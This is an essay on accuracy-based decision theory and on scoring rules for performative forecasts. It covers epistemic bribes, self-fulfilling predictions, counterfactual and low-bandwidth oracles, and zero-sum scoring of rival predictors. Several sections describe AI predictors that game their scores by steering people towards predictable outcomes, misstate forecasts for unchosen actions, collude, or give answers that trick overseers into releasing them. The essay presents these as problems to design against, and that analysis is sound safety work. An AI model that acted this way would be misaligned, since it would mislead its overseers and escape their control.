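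Epistemic decision theory treats each possible set of credences as an option and accuracy as the thing to maximize. Greaves and Wallace's argument for conditionalisation is one example. Such arguments usually assume that having a credence in a proposition does not affect whether it is true. Hilary Greaves dropped that assumption in a 2013 paper, *Epistemic Decision Theory*, and found that maximizing accuracy can then mean believing something plainly false.

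### The imps

In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein (2017) call one of Greaves's cases the most vexing. Emily walks through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If c is her credence that the first child is there, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − c/2 of coming out to play. Emily must choose c and, for each of the other children, a credence that the child will come out.

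For the ten, she can do no better than match their chance. Her total expected Brier loss over the eleven questions is then

(1 − c)² + 10(c/2)(1 − c/2) = 1 + 3c − 1.5c².

| Credence in the child in view | Chance of each other child | Divergence | Outcome uncertainty | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

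Emily's expected loss is highest if she believes what she sees, that the child is there. If she can persuade herself that the child is not there, she will be completely wrong about that but completely right about ten other things. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe.

How much Emily can gain by doubting what she sees depends on the number of children in the summerhouse and on the scoring rule. With n children, her expected loss is n/4 if she believes the evidence and 1 if she denies it. With four children every credence does equally well, and with fewer she should believe what she sees. Under the logarithmic rule, giving zero credence to a child who is there brings an infinite loss. But with ten children in the summerhouse her best credence would still be only about 0.06, for a total loss of about 4.2, compared with 6.9 if she fully believed the evidence. Konek and Levinstein note that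 for any measure of accuracy, one can construct a case in which going against the evidence improves the expected score.

Emily should take the trade under both main versions of practical decision theory. The evidential version judges an act by what is likely given that one does it, and the causal version by what the act would bring about. They agree in her case because her credence causes the children to come out. They can disagree when a credence is only a sign of the truth, as in Greaves's epistemic version of Newcomb's problem, the puzzle in which a person's choice is evidence of what a box already contains.

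In an invented case of this type, a gene tends to make people confident that they carry it. Among people with credence x that they have the gene, a proportion 0.1 + 0.8x have it. Someone whose credence is now 0.5 is considering becoming certain. Under the evidential version, certainty has an expected loss of 0.10 and her present credence 0.25, so certainty is better. The case is symmetrical, so this holds whether she becomes certain that she has the gene or that she doesn't. Under the causal version, certainty has an expected loss of 0.50, because her credence doesn't affect whether she has the gene. A variant of the causal version deals well with most of Greaves's cases, but she argues that any plausible theory built on accuracy will recommend the bribe.

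### Credences that make themselves true

In Greaves's case of the leap, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is also x, so any credence he adopts matches the chance. His expected Brier loss is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 when x is 0.5 and zero when he is certain of either success or failure. A theory that counts the effects of his credence on the outcome therefore permits only the two extremes.

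Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* uses a similar example to question the standard accuracy arguments. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Suppose your prior credence in success, conditional on such information, was 0.5. If you conditionalise, you adopt 0.5, the credence with the highest expected loss. Greaves and Wallace's proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that the credence you adopt does not affect the facts used to score it.

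According to Carr, this leaves accuracy theorists with a dilemma. If they count the consequences of adopting a credence, they can say that rational belief aims at the truth, but they must give up conditionalisation and even the rule that credences obey the laws of probability. If they ignore the consequences, they keep both rules but can no longer explain why anyone should follow them. Carr prefers to keep the rules, and argues that until someone justifies the quantity the rules maximize, calling it "expected accuracy" explains nothing. On this view, Emily should believe that the child she sees is there, and you should approach the handstand with a credence of 0.5.

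By contrast, Michael Caie argued in 2013 that it can be rational to have credences that break the laws of probability. A variant of another of Greaves's cases shows how this could improve a score. Alice's boss will promote her if and only if her credence in being promoted is below 0.5. If her credences in promotion and no promotion add up to 1, her total loss on the two is at least 0.5. If she gives 0.5 to promotion and 1 to no promotion, she does not get promoted and her loss is only 0.25. But these credences would be a poor guide to action, because she would pay 1.50 for two tickets, one on each outcome, when only one of them will pay 1.

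Konek and Levinstein say that Alice is irrational whatever credence she adopts, and they blame her situation, not the theory. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen 2021) recommends suspending judgment in a related case, the Probabilistic Liar, where having a credence in a claim is evidence about whether the claim is true. A predictor could do the same if its overseers let it abstain. The bribe needs a different answer, because Emily has a good credence available and would give it up for a better total score.

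### Which way belief should fit

Konek and Levinstein's own solution starts from an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes butter when he bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Similarly, a desire succeeds when the world comes to fit it, whereas a belief succeeds when it fits the world. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit.

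Konek and Levinstein therefore separate the question of how well a credence fits the facts from the question of how much accuracy adopting it would bring about. In the notation for performative forecasts, let p be a person's current credence and r an alternative. For the first question, the alternative's score is S(r, f(p)), with the facts as they are under p. For the second, it is S(r, f(r)), with the facts as they would become under r. Konek and Levinstein argue that only the first question is about epistemic rationality. The second is practical, even for someone who cares only about accuracy, and one could equally ask it about building a particle collider or reading one's sister's diary.

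If Emily takes the bribe, all ten children come out and her loss is 1. Given those facts, credences of 1 for all eleven children would have a loss of zero. She knows this, so her state is irrational by her own standards. But adopting those credences would raise her expected loss to 5, because she would then believe in the first child and only about half of the others would come out. Konek and Levinstein consider this irrelevant, since a better description of the facts exists and she is in a position to know it.

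They are much more permissive about the leap. Whatever credence Bob has, it matches his chance of success, so no credence he could have is irrational. A belief gets full credit for being true even if it made itself true, but no extra credit for doing so. If Bob wants to get across, he has a practical reason to be certain that he will.

This separation explains the conflicting intuitions about both cases, but it has a technical weakness. Once Emily has denied the child in view, she is certain that she is right about all eleven children. Her expected loss by her own credences is therefore zero and, by immodesty, she prefers no alternative. To fault her, Konek and Levinstein add the principle that she should estimate accuracy using the objective chances she knows, even where her credences differ from them. They concede that this principle is not fully general, since a bribe could instead reward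 false credences about the chances themselves. A predictor that has accepted such a bribe may be unable to detect its mistake.

Carr's challenge is that a theory that tells Emily to reject the more accurate option no longer seems to aim at accuracy. Konek and Levinstein reply with an analogy. A man who wants to give his partner a present she desires could buy socks and slip her a pill that makes her desire socks. The gift would very reliably match her desires, but a good giver finds out what she already wants. Beliefs, they say, should likewise achieve accuracy by matching the facts as they already are, rather than by changing them.

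The analogy is persuasive about what we value in a gift, but it appears to rely on a rule about the right way to get a match as well as on the value of the match itself. *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism* endorses Sophie Horowitz's observation that a theory is not really consequentialist if it needs a further norm to identify the good consequences. Konek and Levinstein could answer that the only value they use is the accuracy of a state at a world. That may let them keep calling their theory consequentialist, but they would be conceding to Carr that rational belief does not consist in bringing about as much accuracy as possible.

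James Joyce appealed to a related idea, ratifiability, in a 2018 chapter on the scope of epistemic consequentialism. An option is ratifiable if someone who had settled on it would still find no alternative better. Whether this rules out the bribe depends on what the alternatives are. If Emily has denied that the child is there and considers the act of changing her mind, she will expect her loss to rise from 1 to 2.5, so the denial is ratifiable. If she compares her credences with other credences while holding the facts fixed, the denial is not ratifiable. Under this second comparison, the ratifiable credences are exactly the fixed points, which gives the same results as Konek and Levinstein's theory and permits Bob any credence.

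### Trading one belief against another

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects to any attempt to derive what we should believe from the value of having true beliefs. In ethics, a theory that adds up everyone's welfare may require sacrificing one person to benefit others, and critics object that this ignores the separateness of persons. Berker argues that adding up accuracy ignores the separateness of propositions in the same way. Ten true beliefs about the other children do nothing to justify a false one about the child in view. He thinks the objection is even stronger here than in ethics, where some sacrifices are at least arguably justified.

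Defenders of the trade can question the intuition. Richard Pettigrew holds that accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic virtue and that the others are good because they promote it, so following the evidence is valuable because it usually leads to accurate beliefs. Defenders can then reply to Berker that our dislike of the bribe is a habit from ordinary life, where denying what is in front of us almost never makes our other beliefs more accurate. This position is consistent, but it makes Emily's accuracy about the first child worth no more than her accuracy about any other child, which is hard to accept if she is about to ride a bicycle down the path where the first child is playing.

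The objection to trade-offs doesn't apply to Bob, who gives up no true belief to gain another. But Carr recounts a case from Berker that also involves no trade-off. A patient will recover if she believes she will, and her evidence is that 80 per cent of people with her illness do not recover. Intuitively, she isn't obliged to adopt the belief just because it would be true. Her confidence would be a lucky guess if she had only the statistic. But if she also knows that believing brings recovery, then once she is confident, her total evidence supports her confidence, as Bob's supports his. Her confidence would be accurate and she could safely base plans on it, but it would not show that she was any better at judging other patients' chances.

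### Licensing a world model

A licensing rule that averages scores over many questions always lets a gain on one question make up for a loss on another. This is usually harmless. If a candidate is worse at forecasting wind but better at forecasting rain, its errors about wind did not cause its success with rain, and the overseers can decide how much each matters. The case of the imps is different because the false belief causes the gains on the other questions.

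The same thing could happen with a published forecast. In a hypothetical office, a screen shows a model's forecasts of whether the lift is working and whether each of ten people will take the stairs. The lift is working. If the screen shows this, each person is equally likely to take the lift or the stairs, but if it shows that the lift is certainly broken, all ten take the stairs. The table gives each model's total expected Brier loss, depending on which model's forecasts are on the screen.

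| Forecasts on the screen | Honest model (lift works; stairs 0.5) | False model (lift broken; stairs 1) | Third model (lift works; stairs 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model's | 2.5 | 6 | 5 |
| False model's | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Third model's | 2.5 | 6 | 5 |

If the overseers give each model its own period of use, the false model wins with a loss of 1. If it is already in use, it also beats the honest model in a paired comparison on the same events, with a loss of 1 to the honest model's 2.5. The third model would show that the false model is wrong, but it does badly once its own forecasts are on the screen. Judging the false model by direction of fit requires comparing it with the best description of the facts, which may not be among the candidates. Scoring each question separately is a simple check, because the false model's loss on the question about the lift is 1 every time.

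An agent that chooses its own world model faces Emily's choice. If it picks the model with the best expected accuracy, counting each model's effects on its actions, it may adopt a false belief that makes its surroundings more predictable. For example, an agent that believes the lift is broken will carry every parcel up the stairs and never test the belief. If the agent leaves those effects out and uses only its present probabilities, it avoids the bribe, but because of immodesty it will not approve any rival model whose forecasts it already knows.

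Konek and Levinstein's distinction suggests that whether a model's forecasts fit the facts is a question about knowledge, while installing the model is an act that overseers should judge by everything they care about. A rule that counts a model's influence but values only the resulting accuracy is a poor guide to both, because it rewards the false model for making people predictable and gives no weight to the ten people who climbed the stairs for no reason.

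Scoring each question separately does not help when a forecast makes itself true. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 fit the facts they create equally well and have the same Brier loss. The overseers have good reason to prefer 0.1 because far fewer banks will fail, but that reason concerns what happens to depositors, not the forecast's accuracy.

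## Scoring designs that remove the reward for influence

Overseers who would rather print 0.1 than 0.9 have a further problem if the score gives the predictor a reason to choose between them. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by Abram Demski, illustrates this problem with a company's machine that answers questions about the future and learns by reducing its prediction error. An intern notices that several different answers might each come true if people heard them, so something must determine which one the machine gives. A mathematician objects that the machine only adjusts its answers towards past observations and doesn't plan for a good score. Such adjustments might cycle without ever settling on a self-fulfilling answer.

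In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) suggested that a machine would not search for self-fulfilling answers by default, because it would not identify the predictor in its world model as itself. In the discussion that followed, Demski described a user who often asks the machine what she will do next and then tends to do what it predicts. Her behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next forecasts make her more regular still, until they reach a fixed point that neither was looking for. Lukas Finnveden argued that training will tend to produce self-fulfilling forecasts if the forecasts affect the data used to evaluate them, and probably won't if they can't.

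### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which can earn a reward only for answers that nobody reads. They deliberately assume the worst, an oracle that maximizes its reward and can find an answer that would trick people into releasing it from their control. Each question goes through four steps:

1. The oracle gives its answer, which nobody sees yet.
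2. A random draw determines whether the answer will stay hidden. The probability of this is small.
3. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper rule.
4. If not, the overseers give the oracle a reward of zero, switch it off, and only then read the answer.

For a yes-or-no event, the best answer is the probability of the event given that nobody sees the answer. A hidden answer cannot change that probability, so McCarthy's condition holds whenever the predictor is scored. In the invented bank example, suppose that 20 per cent of banks suffer a run when the newspaper prints nothing. Without publication, a forecast of 0.2 has an expected Brier loss of 0.16, compared with 0.65 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.80 for certainty of a run, so a predictor can no longer gain by starting runs.

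But this method tests accuracy only in a world without the forecast. Once the newspaper prints 0.2, the probability of a run falls to 0.158, and the gap can be much larger. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecasts were hidden, the profits were the whole numbers from 0 to 25. When investors and customers saw a forecast, the company made 70 per cent of its hidden-case profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and the only accurate public forecast for it was 10.5. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not. By these formulas, a network that predicts every hidden-case profit exactly has an average squared error of about 19 when the same forecasts are public.

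This gap is welcome if the purpose of a forecast is to warn people. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants self-negating prophecies. A hospital, for example, wants to know what would happen to a patient if nobody intervened. The doctors need to remember that the forecast assumes no intervention, and the overseers should not count it as an error when the treated patient recovers.

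The method needs a lot of forecasts. If the overseers hide one forecast in 100, collecting the 144 events needed in the earlier paired comparison would take 14,400 forecasts. In a hospital, hiding forecasts disadvantages the held-out patients, as discussed earlier. The overseers also have to carry out whatever the question assumes. A question about whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden.

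When an oracle's answer is hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle for a replacement, because the first oracle could then score best by predicting how people would react to the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the model that the system uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, but this leaves no unread forecasts to score, so overseers would still need another test of whether the model is right.

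Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that the overseers consider safe. People read every answer, so the oracle can still earn a better score by influencing them. If the question is which company's share price will rise most, naming a company may attract enough buyers to make the answer right. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. The newspaper's question about the bank fails this test, and even a list containing only 0.1 and 0.9 would let the predictor start a run.

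Several short answers can also add up to a long one. Suppose the overseers trust messages of up to 5 bits, and they ask each of two oracles for half of a 10-bit answer. If they can't check the first half before they receive the second, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. The same could happen with a single oracle that maximizes its total reward over many questions.

### Forecasts for each possible response

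A hidden forecast covers only what will happen if people do nothing in response, but they usually also want to know what will happen if they act. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* suggests having the machine first predict what will happen if everyone ignores its forecasts and those of any similar predictor. It then predicts what will happen if people take a particular action. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast temperatures separately for different levels of pollution.

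Boeken and colleagues work out when such conditional forecasts solve the problem. In their Covid example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half. Distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and without it there is always one. No single forecast can be accurate, for the same reason as in the example of the school that helped pupils at risk of dropping out. But a pair of forecasts can be accurate if one gives many cases a probability of one without distancing and the other gives them a probability of zero with it. The officials then choose distancing and find that the forecast for it was right. The forecast for no distancing was right too, although nobody observes this.

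The pair works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the officials' decision, so it makes no further difference once the policy is given. If people also stay at home because the forecast frightened them, the number of cases under either policy still depends on the forecast, and an accurate pair may not exist. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can affect which others, an accurate conditional forecast is certain to exist exactly when the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. They acknowledge that assuming every route is blocked may be hard to justify in practice.

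Where the condition does block every route by which a forecast can affect the outcome, it also ends the cycle of refitting. In the earlier hospital example, the separate forecasts with and without treatment stay accurate whatever the doctors decide. If every action has some chance of being taken, one refit to enough data gives the right forecasts, and further refits don't change them.

Even when an accurate conditional forecast exists, it may not earn the best score. Suppose traffic is hard to predict on one road and easy to predict on another. A forecaster can predict a terrible jam on the first road so that all the drivers take the second, where the forecaster will score well. Nobody will find out that the prediction for the first road was false, because nobody will have driven on it.

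Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can reward a false forecast even about the action people take. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 under one policy and 0.9 under another, and officials choose the second policy only if the forecast for it is exactly 0.8. An honest forecaster says 0.9, so officials choose the first policy and her expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she says 0.8 instead, they choose the second policy and her expected loss falls to 0.10, although her forecast is wrong by 0.1. Officials don't behave like this, but a scoring rule meant to work for every possible reaction has to work for this one. The theorem covers any rule, including the Brier and logarithmic rules, under which a slightly false forecast of an easy case can score better than a true forecast of a hard one. Overseers must therefore either assume something about how people react or score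 something other than single outcomes.

One of the two solutions in the paper takes the second option by scoring the divergence alone, which removes the benefit of making outcomes more predictable. The overseers cannot observe the divergence, but they can estimate it from repeated events. If n events followed the same action and the same forecast p, and a proportion o of them happened, the estimate for the Brier rule is

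(o − p)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1).

The first part is the reliability term from Murphy's decomposition, and the second corrects for the average amount that chance adds to it. The estimate can be negative on a given record, but its expected value equals the divergence whenever n is at least 2. This also works for ordinary published forecasts, as long as an accurate forecast exists. In the linear example from the discussion of performative forecasts, the expected penalty is now 0.0028 for the exaggerated forecast of 0.767 and zero for the accurate forecast of 0.7.

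This score would be a poor licensing rule. It gives the three accurate forecasts of a bank run the same expected penalty of zero, so it no longer favours 0.9 over 0.6, but it doesn't help anyone avoid the run. More seriously, the formula assumes that all n events have the same true probability. In the rain record from the first section, the forecaster who said 0.5 every day would get an estimate just below zero, and the one who could tell wet days from dry ones would get a worse estimate of about 0.008. Overseers would first have to group the days by everything relevant known about them, and few records are long enough for that.

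### Forecasts that guide a decision

The alternative is to assume how people react to a forecast, most naturally that they choose whichever action looks best. According to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Othman and Sandholm were the first to formally analyse a decision maker who acts on expert forecasts. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes the usual model. The decision maker fixes a rule for choosing an action, the expert forecasts the outcome of every action, and the expert's payment depends on the action taken and its outcome. Since only one action is taken, ordinary proper scores test only the forecast for that action.

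In Othman and Sandholm's example, one action (here, launching product A) succeeds with probability 0.5 and another (launching product B) with probability 0.25. The decision maker picks the action with the higher forecast. The table compares an honest expert with two dishonest ones under four scoring methods, the last three of which are explained below.

| Forecasts for A and B | Ordinary Brier loss (lower is better) | Weighted Brier loss (lower is better) | Payment for success (higher is better) | Payment for success plus accuracy bonus (higher is better) |
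|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.25 (honest) | 0.2500 | 0.4375 | 0.50 | 0.6500 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.5275 | 0.25 | 0.4125 |
| 0.90 and 0.25 | 0.4100 | 0.5975 | 0.50 | 0.6180 |

Under the ordinary Brier loss, the expert does best by understating product A's chance of success so that the firm launches B, which is more likely to fail but easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision maker always picks the action that looks best.

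Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that randomising the decision removes the reward for influencing it. Suppose the firm launches the product with the higher forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other one 5 per cent of the time, and divides the expert's loss by the probability of the launch that produced it. A loss on the less likely launch is multiplied by 20. On average the probabilities cancel, so the expected loss is the sum of the expected losses on both products, whichever one the firm favours. The expert can no longer gain by steering the choice and does best by reporting both probabilities honestly.

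The random launches reduce the firm's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4875, which it may be able to accept. But the method requires every action to have some chance of being chosen, and a hospital can't give patients a treatment it believes to be deadly, even once in 1,000 cases. Hudson (2025) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of data.

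Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 to pay the expert in proportion to the decision maker's utility, which here means 1 for a successful launch and nothing for a failure. The expert then wants the firm to launch A as much as the firm does. But an expert who exaggerates A's chances to 0.9 earns as much as an honest one, as the last row of the table shows, so this payment, like the hospital trial described earlier, tests the decision but hardly tests the forecast.

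The other solution from Boeken and colleagues adds a small accuracy bonus to this payment. In the last column, the expert also receives 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss) on the product launched, which makes honesty about A strictly best for the expert. The bonus has to be small. With a bonus of 5 × (1 − Brier loss), the original problem would return, because the expert would get 4.25 for honesty and about 4.31 for talking down A. Their theorem guarantees that the bonus works if the multiplier is smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two actions, so the decision maker needs to know a lower limit for that gap. Even then, she has no guarantee that the forecasts for the actions she rejects are accurate.

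The main difficulty is stating the utility. In the bank run example, rewarding a predictor for each bank that survives would give it a reason to say 0.1 instead of 0.9, the forecast the overseers want. But the overseers would need a measure of everything that matters to them. Hudson also points out that a predictor's advice might lead to outcomes that change the decision maker's values or her ability to report them honestly. A reward for survival might also give a predictor a reason to conceal that a bank was about to fail.

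### Two predictors in a zero-sum contest

Hudson's own proposal avoids specifying a utility by scoring two or more predictors against each other. In one example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death is above 70 per cent. Patients of a certain type have a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. The single forecast with the best Brier score is exactly 70 per cent, so these patients get no extra care and nine in ten of them die.

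Scoring conditional forecasts in the ordinary way still rewards influence. Suppose a predictor gives a 90 per cent risk of death without extra care and a 95 per cent risk with it. This persuades the doctors to withhold the care, and the predictor's expected Brier loss is 0.09. Honest forecasts would save most of the patients but have a higher expected loss of 0.16.

With two predictors, each can be scored by its own proper score minus the other's. If one steers the doctors towards an easier case, both proper scores improve, and the difference between two accurate predictors stays at zero. Hudson pairs this score with a decision rule that uses only the most favourable forecast for each action and then picks the best action. If one predictor forecasts that 95 per cent will die with extra care, its rival can give an honest forecast of 20 per cent. The doctors then give the care, and the honest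 predictor wins by about 0.56.

Hudson proves that, with this rule, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no predictor can improve its score by changing only its own forecasts. There are two cases:

- Someone exaggerates the merits of a bad action and gets it chosen. A rival can then forecast that action honestly without changing the decision, and win.
- Someone understates the merits of the best action. A rival can describe it honestly, which is enough to get it chosen, and win.

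The same result holds for two predictors if the decision maker averages their forecasts and her preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scores can achieve this without treating some outcomes as better than others. Honest forecasts about actions are therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

The list of actions has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to choose, so the forecasts can still influence which meal the professor picks there. Detailed lists get long, but a search that repeatedly discards half of the remaining actions needs only about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions.

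Hudson (2024), the preprint of the same paper, tests the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favoured actions with higher expected utility. Training took account of how each forecast affected the decision, to make manipulation as easy as possible to learn.

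Models trained on an ordinary score became the most accurate about the actions taken. But after an early improvement, their accuracy over all eight actions fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped rising. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy improved and utility kept rising. In another experiment, zero-sum training with two differing forecasts from one model removed manipulation that the model had already learned. It did so faster and more completely than training in which forecasts could not affect the decision. The results are encouraging but come from an artificial world, and Hudson says the next step is to test with real data.

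The paired comparison of an incumbent and a candidate already measures the zero-sum score, yet a candidate could still win it by influencing coin tosses. Hudson's theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and the incumbent didn't know that the candidate was influencing the tosses. If both predictors know the true probabilities, neither has an expected lead and replacing the incumbent can't be expected to improve accuracy, so the assumption fails in just those cases where a licensing decision matters.

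Scoring can again reward steering when one predictor knows more than the other. In an invented example, both predictors know that action A succeeds with probability 0.8. Only the candidate knows that action B succeeds with probability 0.7, and the incumbent forecasts 0.5. The decision maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action.

| Candidate's forecast for B | Action taken | Chance of success | Candidate's expected lead |
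|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (honest) | A | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.81 | B | 0.7 | 0.028 |

The candidate gains by exaggerating, because the decision maker then takes the action whose outcome the incumbent predicts worst. Averaging the forecasts doesn't prevent this. The candidate could report a probability of 0.7 for B and falsely report 0.39 for A. The averages would be 0.595 for A and 0.6 for B, so the decision maker would choose B, and the candidate would have an expected lead of 0.04. The false forecast for A would not be scored, because the decision maker didn't choose A. Hudson's simulation suggests that small differences between two forecasts from the same model do not cause dishonesty, but a candidate with new data may differ from the incumbent by much more.

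Collusion is less of a worry if the predictors care only about their scores, because one can gain only what the other loses. It becomes a worry if they share another interest. For example, a developer who supplies both may not mind which one wins as long as the overseers keep using its products. Predictors may also coordinate without a shared interest. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* points out that two predictors that repeatedly receive each other's forecasts could gradually move towards a fixed point, even if neither has a model of itself.

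Another approach is to build a predictor that has no goals. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would develop theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. If its training rewards only the probabilities that follow from the data and the theories, it does not favour answers that make the world more predictable. This would not protect a licensing rule by itself, because choosing among several such systems by their scores in use would still favour influence, as it did with forecasts reached by refitting.

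The scoring designs therefore depend on different assumptions, and each leaves a different problem for the overseers.

| Design | Main assumptions | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Score only hidden forecasts | Hiding is random, nobody asks a substitute predictor, and the predictor cannot tamper with the scoring | Accuracy once people read the forecast |
| Allow only a short list of answers | Every listed answer is safe, and only the present question affects the reward | Self-fulfilling answers on the list |
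| Score conditional forecasts with an ordinary proper rule | The condition blocks every route from forecast to outcome | Steering people towards predictable actions |
| Estimate the divergence | An accurate forecast exists, and events with the same true probability recur | Choosing between accurate forecasts |
| Randomise decisions | Every action has a known chance of being taken | Harm from bad actions taken at random |
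| Pay for utility plus a small accuracy bonus | The overseers can measure utility and know a lower limit for the gap between actions | Accuracy about rejected actions |
| Score predictors against each other | All of them know the true probabilities and care only about their scores | Steering towards actions that a less informed rival misjudges |

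## Being hard to bet against as the criterion

A probability can also serve as a price. Suppose a predictor that gives an event a probability of 0.6 must buy or sell any number of tickets at 0.60 each, and each ticket pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Overseers could accept the predictor if no bettor of a specified kind can make an unlimited profit from its prices while risking only a limited loss. Unlike a fixed pass mark, this test doesn't fail a forecaster who knows that a coin is fair, because nobody can expect to profit from tickets on heads at 0.50.

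### Dutch books

A forecaster fails this criterion most obviously by offering prices that let a bettor win whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance of winning an election. A bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on each party for 0.60, and each ticket pays 1 if its party wins. The bettor collects 1.20 and pays out on at most one ticket, so she keeps at least 0.20.

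Other Dutch books are harder to spot. In an invented example, a predictor gives a recession a probability of 0.5, gives a bank a 0.4 chance of failing if there is a recession, and gives a 0.3 chance to both happening. The last figure should be 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. A bettor makes three trades:

- She sells a ticket on "recession and failure" for 0.30.
- She pays 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if the bank fails in a recession, with a refund if there is no recession.
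- She pays 0.20 for four tenths of a ticket on a recession.

She has spent a net 0.30, and she makes 0.10 whether or not there is a recession. If there is one, the first two tickets cancel and the third trade pays her 0.40. If there isn't, she gets the 0.40 refund.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used arguments of this kind to defend the ordinary laws of probability. Prices that obey those laws are called coherent, and they rule out Dutch books. But a predictor that gives a desert a 0.99 chance of rain every day is coherent as long as it gives dry weather 0.01. Nobody is certain to win against it on a particular day, but anyone who sells it tickets on rain every day will make money over time. Coherence is also too strict a requirement for a predictor that needs time to compute. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so a coherent predictor must give it the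 same probability as 1 + 1 = 2.

### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, deal with both difficulties by letting the bettors trade forever while limiting how much they can compute. Their setting is mathematics, where a predictor can learn just by thinking for longer. It has three parts:

- A deductive process, such as a community of mathematicians, publishes a growing list of proved sentences.
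- A market gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 each day. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
- Traders decide each day how many shares to buy or sell. Their orders may depend on all the prices so far, including today's, but only continuously, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at some exact price.

A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out her strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Her shares have a possible value under each way of labelling the sentences true or false that the proofs published so far have not ruled out by simple logic. Subtracting what she has paid gives a possible net worth. She exploits the market if her possible net worth, over all days and all such labellings, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. The logical induction criterion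 is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, a trader buys one share a day, and a proof appears on day 10. On day 9, her net worth could be as low as −4.50. From day 10, every share is certainly worth 1, so she gains 0.50 a day forever and exploits the market. She can also profit from sentences that are never proved individually. Suppose she spends 5 on ten shares of one sentence at 0.20 and ten of another at 0.30. Once there is a proof that at least one of the sentences is true, her shares are worth at least 10.

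The limit on losses is essential because without it, a gambler could count as exploiting a price that was exactly right. If she doubles her stake after each loss on a fair coin, she is certain to come out ahead sooner or later, but ten losses in a row would leave her down by 1,023 times her first stake.

### Setting the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion for any deductive process. It sets each day's prices by working out how traders would respond to them. This is easy with one trader and one sentence. If she would buy at 0 and sell at 1, there is a price in between at which she does neither, because her orders vary continuously with the price. If she would still buy at 1, the algorithm sets the price at 1, and she can't gain because no share is worth more. If she would sell even at 0, it sets the price at 0, and she receives nothing for what she sells.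 For many sentences at once, a fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist, as it did for performative forecasts.

The algorithm treats many traders as one by adding up their orders. Suppose that at price p one trader orders 2(0.9 − p) shares and another orders 0.3 − p, where a negative order is a sale. At a price of 0.70, the first buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4, so the combined order is zero.

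More traders join the combination each day. Each has a budget that caps its losses, and the algorithm gives later traders ever smaller weights, so their total losses stay limited. If one trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would share in its unlimited profit and take only limited losses from the rest. But the combined trader can gain almost nothing at the market's prices, so no trader in the list can exploit the market.

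### Learning, calibration and self-trust

Many good properties follow from this criterion, and the proofs mostly describe a trader who would get rich if the property failed. For example, the price of every sentence must settle. If a price kept swinging from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 0.20 each time. The prices the market settles on are also coherent.

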